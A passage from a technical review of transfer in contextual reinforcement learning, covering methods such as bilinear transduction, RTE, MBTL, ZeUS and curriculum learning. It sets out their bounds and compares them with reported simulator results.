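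Here $\kappa$ measures how unevenly the training data cover the blocks, $M$ is the largest possible answer, and $\sigma$ measures how much the vectors vary in the direction where they vary least. Under the coverage condition, $\kappa$ is at least 3. With $\kappa=3$, $M=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the factor is 9,225, so guaranteeing a test error of 0.01 requires a training error of about one millionth.

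The method worked well on periodic functions but poorly on polynomials. Rank alone can't explain the difference, because a quadratic has rank only 3: $(x'+\Delta)^2=x'^2+2x'\Delta+\Delta^2$. A small $\sigma$ would explain it, since the powers of a number between $-1$ and 1 are hard to tell apart. The method also extrapolated no further beyond the training range than the width of that range. For the carts, no two training frictions differ by more than 0.10, so the learner can't extrapolate to frictions above 0.30.

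Netanyahu and colleagues then trained simulated robots to imitate expert demonstrations. In one test, a slider had to strike a ball so it rolled to a target. Training used masses from 60 to 130, and testing used masses from 5 to 15. Their method's average error was 0.149, compared with 0.469 for an ordinary network, 0.274 for the best alternative and 0.105 for the expert. When a robot arm had to push an object to goals on the other side of the table, their method's error was 0.020, against 0.159 for the best alternative. On an easier reaching task, a linear model did just as well. Because these learners predict actions, the bilinear structure has to hold for the expert's policy, not just for the rewards and transitions.

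*Compositional Conservatism* (2024) applies the method to offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has only a fixed set of recorded data.

### The relational approach to whole tasks

*Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (Ousherovitch and Wang, May 2026) extended transduction from inputs to whole tasks, where a task is a function to predict, such as a parabola with a particular curvature. Its Relational Task Extrapolator (RTE) describes a new task as a known anchor task plus a transformation.

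RTE trains on pairs of known tasks, learning to predict one task's outputs from those of the other, called the anchor, and the transformation between them. For a new task, it receives a few examples of inputs and outputs. When tasks vary continuously, it computes an embedding from those examples, takes the nearest training task as the anchor and uses the difference between the two tasks' embeddings as the transformation. For discrete changes, such as composing two functions, it searches for the anchor and transformation that best explain the examples. Training in the discrete case normally requires labels for how the tasks are related.

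#### The three assumptions

The theory assumes smoothness, coverage and low rank. Smoothness means that a task's outputs are Lipschitz in its parameters, with constant $L_M$. If the function to predict is an optimal policy, this is the policy assumption from the first section, so the theory doesn't cover policies that jump. Coverage means that training included both the anchor and the transformation, though not necessarily together. Low rank means that they combine through an inner product, as in bilinear transduction. The resulting bound on the target error is

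$$L_M^2\,\kappa^2\Big(1+C\,\frac{M^4}{\sigma^4}\Big)\times\text{training error}$$

This coverage condition is too weak. In Ousherovitch and Wang's example, the learner sees anchor A under transformation 1 and anchor B under transformation 2, and is supposed to predict A under transformation 2. If these two known entries in a rank-1 table are 2 and 6, the two missing entries must multiply to 12, but they could be 4 and 3 or 2 and 6. The learner also needs to see B under transformation 1, as the block condition of Netanyahu and colleagues requires. The factor $L_M^2$ is also a problem, because if all tasks are identical, $L_M$ is 0 and the bound implies perfect predictions no matter how badly the model fits its training data.

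#### Results

The experiments used function prediction and language-model tasks, not reinforcement learning. In the quadratic family, for example, the curvature coefficient ranged from 0.5 to 2.5 in training and from 2.5 to 3.5 in testing. The last column gives results for a model that received the true transformation and either the true anchor or the true components.

| Test | Standard model | RTE | True relation given |
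|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratics (squared error) | 120,000 | 733 | 1,140 |
| Cubics | 2.86 | 1.53 | 0.96 |
| Sine wave with a trend | 0.28 | 0.051 | 0.055 |
| Triangle wave with a trend | 0.46 | 0.048 | 0.094 |
| Exponentials | 1.25 | 0.80 | 1.13 |
| Polynomials of degree 9, after lower degrees | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| New compositions of known functions | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Parity of 6 hidden bits, after 2 to 5 (accuracy) | 52.9% | 66.1% | 100% |
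| New pairs of string operations (accuracy) | 19.8% | 45.3% | 76.0% |

The last rows show the two language-model tests. RTE's 66.1% on parity is a modest gain over guessing, which gets about half of the answers right. On the string operations, a stronger baseline that reasoned step by step and took a majority vote over 16 answers scored 30.2%. With only a quarter of the relationship labels, RTE still scored 41.7%.

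The learned transformation helped little on quadratics. In a separate set of runs, the error was 1,097 with it and 1,159 without it, a difference within the margin of error. Using anchors from the more distant half of the training range raised the error to 2,326. Most of the gain therefore came from starting with a nearby task, and Ousherovitch and Wang conclude that "task extrapolation is local". On degree-9 polynomials, a random anchor was much worse than no anchor, with an error of 4.67 compared with 1.38.

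RTE can reach tasks farther from training by applying several small transformations in a row, but the errors build up. On cubics, its error was 4.8 after three steps and 32 after four, compared with 26 and 109 for the standard model at the same distances.

Using RTE to predict optimal policies would raise another problem, because RTE needs examples of the target function. Here those examples would be the best actions in the new task, which the learner doesn't yet know. The learner can observe rewards and transitions by acting, so a more natural use of RTE is to extrapolate those and then plan.

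### What each structure demands of the training tasks

Suppose a family of pendulums has 10 possible masses and 10 possible lengths, and the learner must predict the best torque in a particular state for all 100 combinations. If neighbouring values are too far apart for the Lipschitz bound to be useful, a guarantee based on smoothness alone requires training on all 100.

If the table of best torques has rank 1, one full row and one full column, 19 tasks in all, are enough to fill in the rest. Rank 2 takes 36 tasks and rank 3 takes 51. The rows and columns must also be informative, which for rank 1 means that the entry where they cross can't be zero. This method works for new combinations of known masses and lengths, but an eleventh mass would need a row of its own or a reliable rule for extending the table.

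A learner that uses the symmetry needs only one task if all 100 pendulums are dynamically similar. If their motors don't scale with their size, the ratio of maximum torque to $mgl$ also varies, and the learner has to cover the range of that ratio, which is still one dimension instead of two.

Low rank can also be a property of the transitions. In *The Limits of Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Latent Low-rank Structure*, Sam, Chen and Yu (2024) learn shared features from source tasks, so that the bound on the reward lost while learning the target task no longer depends on the number of states, the number of actions or both. The bound does depend on a coefficient that measures how hard the features are to transfer, and in most of their settings no algorithm can reduce this dependence.

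A learner can't confirm from its training tasks that these structures extend to the target. Suppose a pendulum's motor overheats only when the pendulum is both heavy and long. A learner trained on one row of light pendulums and one column of short ones would find that a rank-1 table fits its data perfectly, but its predictions would be wrong for the heavy, long pendulums it had never tried.

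## Simulator experiments with known task parameters

When researchers know the context of every task in a simulator, they can compare measured losses with the $2Ld$ bound.

Most of these experiments report the generalisation gap, the drop in a policy's return from source to target, instead of the transfer loss. Suppose a policy earns 90 on its source and 65 on the target, where the best possible return is 70. The gap is 25, but the transfer loss is only 5, because most of the drop comes from the target being harder.

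### Choosing which tasks to train on

A human driver following acceleration advice needs each instruction to hold for several seconds, while an automated car can adjust many times a second. In *Temporal Transfer Learning for Traffic Optimization with Coarse-Grained Advisory Autonomy*, Cho, Li and colleagues (2023) used this hold duration, from 0.1 to 40 seconds, as the task parameter. Performance varied erratically with duration when they trained on each one directly, so they trained on a few durations and reused those policies on the rest. To choose the durations, they assumed that a policy's performance falls linearly with the difference between the duration it was trained on and the one it is used on. If training also works equally well at every duration, the best single one to train on is the middle of the range.

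Cho, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the assumption that every task trains equally well. Their method, MBTL, predicts what a policy trained at context $x$ will earn at context $x'$:

$$J(\pi_x,x')\approx J(\pi_x,x)-\theta\,|x-x'|$$

A Gaussian process, which fits a curve and gives the uncertainty at each point, estimates the first term from the policies trained so far. MBTL then picks the source with the largest expected improvement, using an optimistic estimate where the curve is uncertain. Suppose $\theta=1$ and an existing policy scores 0.9 at context 0.5 and 0.5 at context 0.9. If a new policy trained at context 0.8 might score 0.8 there, MBTL predicts a score of 0.7 at context 0.9, an improvement of 0.2. At context 0.5 the new policy would do worse than the existing one, which counts as no improvement. MBTL averages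 these improvements over all targets. After each training run, it tests the new policy on every target and keeps the best policy for each.

Cho and colleagues prove that the average regret per choice tends to zero as the number of choices grows, where regret is the difference between the chosen source and the best next source, given the policies already trained. The result assumes that the performance model is correct, and it doesn't bound the number of policies a task family needs.

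The experiments tested MBTL on 22 task families, each with one varying parameter. Ten families involved traffic, with 40 or 50 tasks each, and varied a parameter such as hold duration, road length or the number of arriving vehicles. The other 12 were standard control problems with 100 tasks each, in which a physical parameter ranged from 0.1 to 10 times its default. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are averaged over all tasks in a family and three random seeds.

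| Training method | Policies | Traffic | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy for all tasks, with the context as input | 1 | 0.606 | 0.696 |
| A separate policy for each task | 40–100 | 0.678 | 0.809 |
| Random sources | 15 | 0.759 | 0.890 |
| Greedy sources, assuming equal training performance | 15 | 0.747 | 0.890 |
| MBTL | 15 | 0.767 | 0.900 |
| Greedy sources, with every result known in advance | All | 0.785 | 0.930 |

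Most of the improvement comes from training several policies and keeping the best one for each target. Policies trained on fifteen random source tasks beat a separate policy for each task by 0.08, and choosing the sources with MBTL adds only about 0.01.

The paper's headline figure, a 43-fold gain in sample efficiency, compares numbers of trained policies. On the two-legged HalfCheetah, when friction or joint stiffness varied, MBTL needed 2.3 policies on average to match the better of the single-task and all-task baselines, while training separately on every task takes 100. The detailed results include a larger ratio, 50, for gravity. The ratio was only 3.4 for road length at traffic signals and 3.1 for acceleration advice on a highway ramp, where one of the three runs needed 32 policies.

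The HalfCheetah ratios are high partly because the baseline was weak. Separate training scored about 0.67, while the best choice of source tasks scored over 0.95, which means many policies did worse on their own task than a policy trained on another task. MBTL had less room for improvement where separate training was reliable. In CartPole with varying cart mass, separate policies scored 0.947 and MBTL scored 0.915.

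Cho and colleagues also checked whether the gap is linear. In many families, the correlation between the measured gap and the linear prediction was between 0.3 and 0.5. A correlation of 0.4 means the prediction accounts for 16% of the variation. The correlation was above 0.6 for energy-saving driving at traffic lights but close to zero for HalfCheetah, where MBTL saved the most training. One explanation is that distance hardly matters in HalfCheetah. Policies trained at one friction did well at almost every other, so a single good policy was enough.

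### Separating difficulty from distance

Zhou, Cho and Wu (2026), in *Structure Detection for Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, separate the effects that the generalisation gap mixes together. They write the performance of a policy from source $x$ on target $y$ as

$$J(\pi_x,y)=C+f(x)+g(y)+h(x,y)$$

where $C$ is the overall average, $f$ is the quality of the policy, $g$ is how easy the target is and $h$ is the effect of the mismatch between them, which is zero when $x=y$. If $f$ is constant and $-h$ is a distance, this simplifies to

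$$J(\pi_x,y)=J(\pi_y,y)-\mathrm{dist}(x,y)$$

The distance is then the transfer loss, with a policy trained on the target used in place of the optimal one. When Zhou and colleagues varied cart mass in CartPole, body size in BipedalWalker, and rainfall in CyclesGym, a crop-management simulator, the loss grew about linearly with the difference in context. This supports a linear model better than the raw gaps do.

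When this pattern holds, choosing sources becomes a clustering problem of minimising the average distance from each target to its nearest source. Before each choice, the method checks for the pattern and uses clustering if it finds it, or an improved version of MBTL's Gaussian process if it doesn't. The check compares the spread of the policies' scores on their own tasks with the spread across targets. It also tests whether, in most dimensions, performance falls on both sides of the source. A task family can pass even if performance falls much faster on one side than on the other.

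They tested the method on contexts with three parameters.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Policies | Random | Gaussian process | Clustering | Switching | Best greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 900 | 12 | 0.9861 | 0.9919 | 0.9896 | 0.9898 | 0.9998 |
| BipedalWalker | 512 | 12 | 0.8051 | 0.8073 | 0.8315 | 0.8261 | 0.8629 |
| IntersectionZoo | 216 | 50 | 0.5288 | 0.5840 | 0.4878 | 0.5682 | 0.6305 |
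| CyclesGym | 216 | 50 | 0.2198 | 0.2193 | 0.2205 | 0.2201 | 0.2214 |

The exception was IntersectionZoo, a driving benchmark that varies traffic flow, the share of automated vehicles and green-light duration, where clustering did worse than choosing sources at random. The switching method never beat both of its components on the same benchmark, but it avoided the worst result of either. On average it closed 29% of the gap between random choice and the best greedy choice, compared with 17% for the Gaussian process alone. A single policy that received the context beat all of these methods on CartPole, with a score of 0.9967, but scored only 0.568 on BipedalWalker.

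### Extrapolating from one training context

Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, train at a single context $c_0$ and use derivatives to estimate what would happen at others. Their method needs to know how fast the reward and the next state change with the context, which a simulator or the equations of motion can sometimes provide. For another context $c$, it approximates the reward by

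$$\hat r_c=r_{c_0}+\frac{\partial r}{\partial c}\Big|_{c_0}(c-c_0)$$

and does the same for the transitions. The context-enhanced Bellman equation is the usual equation for a policy's action values, applied to this approximate task.

#### Why the error grows with the square of the distance

The approximation assumes that the slope at $c_0$ stays the same. If the reward's second derivative is at most $M_r$, the slope can change by at most $M_r t$ at distance $t$ from $c_0$. Adding up these changes over a total distance $d$ gives a reward error of at most

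$$\int_0^d M_r\,t\,dt=\tfrac12M_r\,d^2$$

For example, one of the paper's test rewards is $-10/(1+c)$. Starting from $c_0=0.1$, the straight-line estimate is off by 0.018 at $c=0.15$ and by 0.069 at $c=0.20$, so doubling the distance almost quadruples the error. If the learner kept the old reward, the errors would be 0.40 and 0.76, which is roughly double.

The same reasoning gives a transition error of at most $M_p d^2/2$. Substituting these errors for $L_r d$ and $L_p d$ in the simulation lemma shows that a fixed policy's values in the true and approximate tasks differ by at most

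$$\frac{d^2}{2}\left(\frac{M_r}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma M_p R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)$$

A policy that is optimal for the approximate task loses at most twice this amount on the true one. If $M_r$, $M_p$ and $R_{\max}$ are all 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the loss is at most $100d^2$. To keep it at most 1, each training context can cover everything within 0.1. That takes 5 training contexts on the unit interval and 125 in the unit cube, compared with 100 and a million for the $2Ld$ bound with $L=100$. These counts assume that the linear estimates are valid probabilities. Where an estimate turns negative, correcting it can triple the transition error. This is consistent with the covering lower bound, because the advantage of the better actions in that bound's construction has sharp corners, where the second derivative isn't finite.

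Chapman and colleagues prove their versions using Wasserstein distance, which requires a policy that is smooth across states and a limit on the discount factor. Their proofs treat each context separately, so the policy doesn't have to vary smoothly between tasks. But the limit on the discount factor excludes their experiments. In their pendulum test, a small tilt near the upright position grows by a factor of about 1.035 per step, and multiplying that by $\gamma=0.99$ gives more than 1. For random transitions, the theorem requires a discount factor below 0.125 whenever two states lead to non-overlapping sets of next states, but their gridworld test used 0.9.

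#### What the experiments found

The gridworld was 5×6 with a cliff, and the context was the probability of slipping. Both the true and the approximate equations were solved exactly. Close to the training context, the error in action values grew with the square of the distance from that context, as predicted. However, the transition probabilities in this gridworld are linear in the slipping probability, so their second derivative is zero. The experiment therefore tests only the part of the bound that comes from rewards.

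For continuous control, the method shifts the reward and next state of each recorded transition as the derivatives predict, then labels the result with a nearby context. Chapman and colleagues compared it with ordinary training at one context and with local domain randomisation, which collects real data from nearby contexts. The method and local domain randomisation both used contexts 0.1 away from the original.

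In the simplest test, the next state is $s'=s+a+c$ and the reward is $s'\cdot c$. The new method did about as well as domain randomisation and much better than ordinary training. But the training context was $c=(0,0)$, where every reward is zero, so ordinary training had nothing to learn from. The shifted reward is $(s+a)\cdot c$, while the true reward is $(s+a)\cdot c+|c|^2$. The error, $|c|^2$, is the squared distance from the training context. It is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best.

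The results on harder tasks were mixed:

- **Running speed.** Policies trained to run at speed 2 with either alternative kept nearly all of their performance at target speeds from 0 to 2, where ordinary training did worse. Above 2.6, ordinary training did best.
- **Pendulum.** Both alternatives beat ordinary training when gravity or the goal varied. Changing the length made little difference, and ordinary training did best when the mass was above about 1.6.
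- **Cart and pole.** The new method did best for distant goals, domain randomisation for different pole lengths and ordinary training for different gravity.
- **Four-legged robot.** Both alternatives did better than ordinary training for goals in every direction.

The gains were therefore more consistent when the context changed the goal than when it changed the physics. The method also requires an observable context, and its procedure for altering samples assumes deterministic transitions.

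### Moving the training tasks towards the target

A difficult target can also be easier to learn in stages. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning using Optimal Transport via Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) presents GRADIENT, which builds such a curriculum by moving a distribution of easy tasks towards a distribution of hard ones.

Suppose the easy tasks all have friction 0.1 and the hard ones all have friction 0.5. Mixing the two distributions equally gives tasks at 0.1 and 0.5 but none in between. A Wasserstein barycentre moves the tasks themselves, so halfway through the curriculum they all have friction 0.3. For an easy distribution $\mu$, a hard distribution $\nu$ and progress $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the barycentre is

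$$\rho_\alpha=\arg\min_\rho\,(1-\alpha)\,W_2(\mu,\rho)^2+\alpha\,W_2(\rho,\nu)^2$$

where $W_2$ is a version of Wasserstein distance based on squared distances. (The paper prints the formula without the squares, but then the minimum lies at one of the two ends for any $\alpha$ other than $\tfrac12$.)

The distance between two contexts is meant to reflect how differently a given policy performs in them. Huang and colleagues define it by averaging an on-policy bisimulation distance over the starting states. This is hard to compute, so they often use straight-line distance instead.

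When the best policy for one stage is used in the next, it provably loses at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the two stages. With ten equal stages, the bound for each step is a tenth of the bound for going directly from the easy tasks to the hard ones. The proof covers only task families in which the context sets only the starting state. A policy that is optimal from every state is then optimal at every stage, so the loss comes from starting states that earlier training neglected. The theorem provides no evidence about whether rewards or transitions vary smoothly.

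In a maze where the agent had to start far from the goal, training only on the target distribution failed completely. GRADIENT learned fastest, and even uniformly random starting positions worked better than mixing easy and hard ones. In a task where a point had to pass through a gap in a wall, with the gap's position and width as the context, GRADIENT did about as well as SPDL, an earlier curriculum method based on Gaussian distributions. When a robot arm had to push a box to goals spread along a half-circle, a distribution that a Gaussian fits badly, GRADIENT learned faster than SPDL and reached a higher final return.

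The choice of distance matters in a U-shaped maze, where the two ends are close in a straight line but separated by a wall. Huang and colleagues instead measured distance by the difference in the policy's returns. Early in training these returns were unreliable and the planned path cut through the wall, but the first few stages stayed close enough to the start that the error didn't matter. However, this distance treats two goals in opposite directions as identical if the policy earns the same return on both.

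Klink and colleagues developed a related method at the same time, CURROT, which uses Wasserstein distance to constrain how the curriculum changes. MBTL and its successors instead use distances between contexts to choose a set of policies that covers a whole family of tasks.

### When the controls reverse

The Actuator Inversion Benchmark tests what happens when a few context values require opposite actions. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) builds it from simulated carts, arms and legged robots. In some environments the context reverses the motors or swaps two of them. In others it changes only quantities such as gravity, friction or motor strength, and one policy can do well across all contexts.

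For the cart on a track, reversing the motor changes the next velocity from $(1-c)v+u$ to $(1-c)v-u$. Both have the form $(1-c)v+bu$, with $b=1$ or $b=-1$. If $b$ could take every value in between, the transitions would satisfy the Lipschitz condition under Wasserstein distance, but the best push would still flip at $b=0$, where the motor does nothing. The benchmark leaves out these intermediate values, so a policy trained at one value of $b$ always pushes the wrong way at the other.

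Each environment had 20 training contexts, 20 new ones from the same range and 20 from outside it. Benad and colleagues' method infers the context from recent experience and uses it to generate some of the policy network's weights. On held-out contexts, it scored 58.1% higher on average than a policy trained on randomly varied contexts. It also scored 11.5% higher than an ordinary network given the true context as an extra input.

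A learner can therefore know the context and still use it poorly. With a reversible motor, the right action is the product of $b$ and a function of the state. Generated weights can represent this product directly, while an ordinary network has to approximate it. However, the averages combine environments with reversed controls and ones with gradual changes, so they don't isolate the effect of reversal.

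### How the measurements compare with the bounds

The proved bounds are far too pessimistic for these simulators. Without noise, $L_p$ is infinite under total variation, so there is no bound. If instead the whole context range has length 1 and $L_r$, $L_p$ and $R_{\max}$ are all 1, then $L$ is 10,000 at $\gamma=0.99$, the discount factor in the control experiments. Guaranteeing a loss of at most a tenth of the highest possible value would then take about 1,000 sources. With 15 sources, MBTL scored 0.994 on average across 100 pole masses in CartPole. The comparison isn't exact, because the average can be high despite a few bad failures that a bound would have to cover. But the 2026 coverings of the spring system and CartPole, which required every task to stay within a tolerance, also needed far fewer sources than a worst-case rate implied.

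The shape of the loss depends on which task parameter changes. Most of the patterns below come from Cho and colleagues, who tested policies from each source task on every target task.

| What varied | How well policies transferred |
|---|---|
| Cart mass and pole length in CartPole | Worse as the difference grew |
| Friction for both simulated runners; speed limit at traffic signals | About equally well everywhere |
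| Number of vehicles arriving at traffic signals | Worse from light traffic to heavy traffic |
| Road length at traffic signals | Well within separate blocks of similar lengths |
| Gravity in BipedalWalker | Irregularly |
| Motor direction | Poorly, because the best actions reverse |

A linear model therefore suits some parameters much better than others. The traffic-signal results also show that transfer can depend on direction. Training on heavy traffic may expose a controller to both short and long queues, while training on light traffic includes few long ones. The $2Ld$ bound is the same in both directions, but it is only an upper limit, so the losses can differ.

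The choice of scale could explain some of the irregularity. If 100 parameter values are evenly spaced from 0.1 to 10 times the default, the step from 0.1 to 0.2 counts the same as the step from 9.9 to 10, even though the first doubles the parameter and the second raises it by about 1%. A logarithmic scale might make the loss more regular, as in the family with varying actuator strength.

Transfer can also suffer when training fails on the source task. For a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal on its source, the bound is $2Ld+\varepsilon$, and smoothness across tasks doesn't guarantee that $\varepsilon$ is small or varies smoothly. On the highway ramp with acceleration advice, separately trained policies scored 0.43 on average, while the best greedy choice of sources scored 0.71. Even on its own source task, where $d=0$, a policy can do worse than one trained on another task.

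### What a few chosen parameters leave out

Most of these experiments vary one to four physical parameters at a time, chosen by the experimenters, though a few vary more. A policy that works at every friction in a simulator may still fail on a robot with a loose joint if joint looseness wasn't among the parameters. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, a position paper from April 2026, lists kinds of context that are harder to reduce to a physical quantity, such as uncertain observations, an agent's role in a team and limited resources. It also argues that the field lacks a principled understanding of how to learn from different kinds of context.

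Zhou and colleagues used no more than three task parameters because the number of tasks grows exponentially with the number of parameters. They leave open whether their method works with more.

Simulators also make it easy to find the best policy for each target. With 12 policies and 900 CartPole tasks, that takes 10,800 tests, each of which may need several episodes. On a physical robot, the user would have to try several policies, some of which might damage it, or choose one based on the measured context, which works only if the user can measure the parameters that matter.

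## Experiments in which the task embedding must be learned

In most of the simulator experiments, the researchers knew the friction or mass of every task. A robot on an unfamiliar floor can rely only on its recent experience, which an encoder must turn into an embedding. The task distances in the Lipschitz conditions are then distances between these embeddings.

### From transitions to an embedding

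Sodhani and colleagues built such a learner for block contextual MDPs, which are contextual MDPs where the agent receives rich observations, such as camera images, instead of the state. Their algorithm, ZeUS, uses a network to encode each of the last five transitions separately, then combines the results into one embedding with a simple operation such as a sum or a mean. The policy receives this embedding along with an encoding of the current image. The networks' parameters stay fixed after training, so ZeUS adapts to a new task only through the embedding.

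During training, ZeUS compares two windows of experience, which usually come from different tasks. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be their embeddings, and let $x$ and $x'$ be the encoded images before and after a transition in the first window. Two further networks, $\hat T$ and $\hat R$, predict the next encoded image and the reward. Apart from a weight on the first term, the loss is

$$\big(\lVert z_1-z_2\rVert-\hat d\,\big)^2+\lVert\hat T(x,a,z_1)-x'\rVert^2+\big(\hat R(x,a,z_1)-r\big)^2$$

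The first term, the context loss, pushes the distance between the embeddings towards $\hat d$, an estimate of how differently the two tasks behave. ZeUS has no access to the true contexts, so it computes $\hat d$ by comparing its own networks' predictions under the two embeddings. The other two terms make those predictions accurate. Without them, the encoder could give every task the same embedding, which would make the predictions identical and reduce both $\hat d$ and the context loss to zero.

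With frictions of 0.10 and 0.15, the cart's next velocities differ by 0.05 times its current speed. If the recorded speeds average 1, the two embeddings should end up 0.05 apart. The difference is 0.15 at the cart's top speed of 3, but ZeUS averages over recorded experience because finding the maximum over all states and actions would take too much computation. Averaging weakens the guarantee. If two tasks differ only in the reward for one state, by 1, and that state makes up 1% of the data, their embeddings are only 0.01 apart, so the reward assumption needs $L_r=100$.

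### Repairing the task metric

The theory behind ZeUS uses a maximum. Its task metric is

$$d_{\text{task}}(c,c')=\max_{s,a}\Big\{|r_c(s,a)-r_{c'}(s,a)|+W_{d_{\text{task}}}\big(p_c(\cdot\mid s,a),\,p_{c'}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

The Wasserstein term needs a distance between states to measure how far probability moves, but $d_{\text{task}}$ is a distance between contexts. Since the context stays fixed throughout a task, the Wasserstein term, read literally, equals $d_{\text{task}}(c,c')$ whatever the next states are. The equation then has the form $d=\max|r_c-r_{c'}|+d$, which has no finite solution if the rewards differ. Multiplying the Wasserstein term by $\gamma$ gives the solution $\max|r_c-r_{c'}|/(1-\gamma)$, but this ignores the transitions, so two carts that differ only in friction would be at distance zero.

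Sodhani and colleagues' theorem holds under a reading that their proof suggests, which treats each pair of a state and a context as one state of a larger MDP and applies the bisimulation metric to these pairs. The distance $d_{\text{task}}(c,c')$ between two tasks is then the largest value that the metric of Tao and colleagues takes over the states the tasks share. The theorem states that the optimal values of the two tasks differ by at most $d_{\text{task}}(c,c')/(1-\gamma)$, and under this reading the bound holds even without the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$.

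ZeUS compares predictions one step ahead instead of computing this metric, which amounts to using a fixed distance between encoded states. By the simulation lemma, the optimal values of two tasks then differ by at most $(\Delta_r+\gamma K_V\Delta_p)/(1-\gamma)$, where $\Delta_r$ and $\Delta_p$ are the largest differences in reward and in transitions. The printed constant is correct for this distance if $\gamma K_V\le1$, meaning that the value function is smooth enough across encoded states. The jump in the cart's reward at the edge of the marked stretch violates this condition.

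Sodhani and colleagues also bound how much worse the learned models can be on new data than on the training data. The bound shrinks only with the inverse fourth root of the number of transitions. Even with independent samples, a maximum loss of 1 and a state space that 100 small balls can cover, reducing the sampling term to 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 5.8 million transitions, whereas they trained ZeUS for 1.2 million steps on the families with varying physics.

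### Can five transitions identify a task?

These results apply to a new task only if the encoder finds the right embedding. Sodhani and colleagues therefore assume identifiability, meaning that after some fixed number of steps in a new task, the encoder's estimate is within $\varepsilon_c$ of the true context. For this to hold, the transitions must contain enough information, which they don't when the cart is at rest, and the encoder must be able to extract it.

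To check the assumption, they trained a small network to predict the true parameter from five steps of a random policy. The loss was between 0.00005 and 0.00008. If this is the mean squared error in the parameter's own units, a typical error is between 0.007 and 0.009. That would be negligible for a walking robot's ground friction, which ranged from 0.8 to 1.35 in training, but for the length of the robot's foot it would be larger than the 0.005 gap between neighbouring tasks. The network was also trained on the true parameters, which ZeUS never receives, so the result is evidence that the five steps contain information about the parameter, but not that ZeUS extracts it.

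### How well ZeUS did

The main experiments covered four task families with varying physics (a running robot's torso length, a walking robot's ground friction and foot length, and the size of a robot finger) and two with varying rewards (a target speed and a goal position). ZeUS did better overall than the alternatives on held-out tasks, with 10 random seeds each. Removing the context loss hurt performance. In the family with varying target speeds, performance fell as the target speed got further from those used in training.

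The test of extrapolation in torso length was easier than a test of pure extrapolation, because only four of the eight test lengths in the published lists lie outside the training range. Of the other four, three are also training lengths and one lies between two training lengths.

Sodhani and colleagues checked whether similar tasks had similar embeddings by ranking pairs of tasks by their difference in torso length and by the distance between their embeddings. The rank correlation was 0.60 with the context loss and 0.23 without it. This is evidence that the context loss improved the ordering, but it doesn't measure the Lipschitz constant, because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the distances and not on their size. A more direct test would be to divide the true differences in rewards and transitions between pairs of held-out tasks by the distance between their embeddings,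 and report the largest ratio. The study trained for smoothness but didn't measure it this way, although a simulator makes this possible.

### When rewards are rare

If an agent earns a reward only at the goal, most of its experience contains no information about the reward function. Zhang and Qian (2025), in *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, address this with an algorithm, SimBelief. It measures the distance between tasks by the differences in reward and next state, and adds a third term, the difference between the actions that a network infers from two consecutive states. SimBelief learns one embedding from these distances and another by reconstructing the details of the specific task, then gives the policy a mixture of the two.

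They prove that a policy's values in two tasks differ by at most this distance. The printed definition lets the state and action differ between the two tasks, so part of the distance can come from the states rather than from the tasks. It makes sense as a distance between tasks only if both are compared at the same state and action.

The experiments ran three seeds on each of six families of simulated robots with sparse rewards. SimBelief generally adapted faster than five other methods. In one test, the goals lay on a larger half-circle than those in training, and the robot reached all five randomly chosen goals within two episodes. Zhang and Qian show the embeddings in t-SNE plots, which draw high-dimensional points on a plane. These plots can reveal clusters but don't preserve distances, so smoothness remains an assumption here.

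### Stretching the embedding

Sodhani and colleagues call the Lipschitz condition "not a limiting assumption", since one can always choose an embedding that satisfies it. This is correct, but satisfying the condition does little to help the learner. For example, multiplying every embedding by 100 divides the Lipschitz constant $L$ by 100 but also multiplies the distance $d$ between tasks by 100, so the bound on transfer loss, $2Ld$, stays the same for every pair of tasks.

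Stretching the embedding also doesn't change the number of training tasks needed. In the earlier example with $L=100$, a learner needed 100 source tasks, each covering an interval of length 0.01. After stretching, $L$ is 1 and each source covers an interval of length 1, but the whole range is now 100 long, so the learner still needs 100 sources. If the intervals kept their original length, 100 of them would cover only a hundredth of the stretched range.

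A bound that leaves out the Lipschitz constant hides this trade-off. For a policy trained at context $c$ and used at $c'$, Sodhani and colleagues bound the loss in action value by

$$\varepsilon_R+\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)}\big(\varepsilon_T+\varepsilon_c+\lVert c-c'\rVert_1\big)$$

where $\varepsilon_R$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are errors of the learned models. Taken at face value, the formula allows one to reduce the loss by dividing all the contexts by 1,000. The proof rules this out by assuming that rewards and transitions change by no more than the distance between contexts, which sets the constant to 1.

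Even then, the bound is too small. In the earlier example with two levers, every reward changes by $\delta$ and the old policy loses $2\delta$ at every step. With $\gamma=0.9$, the loss from the second step onwards is $18\delta$, but the bound is only $4.5\delta$ if the models are perfect. Zhang and Qian's transfer bound has the same form and problem. The $2Ld$ bound avoids this problem by keeping the constant.

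The context loss prevents the embedding from being stretched freely, because it ties the distance between embeddings to a difference in behaviour. The number of balls needed to cover the embeddings then reflects the difficulty of the task family. A learned embedding can reduce that number by placing tasks that behave alike close together, even if their physical parameters differ.

However, it can't always match the distances exactly. Take a base task with two levers and three variants that change the two rewards by $(+1,+1)$, $(-1,+1)$ and $(+1,-1)$. If the agent tries both levers equally often, the rewards of the last two variants differ by 2 on average, so these variants are 2 apart. The base task and the first variant are each 1 away from both of them, so their vectors would both have to be at the midpoint between the last two. But the base task and the first variant are also 1 apart,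 so no set of vectors has these distances, however many dimensions it has.

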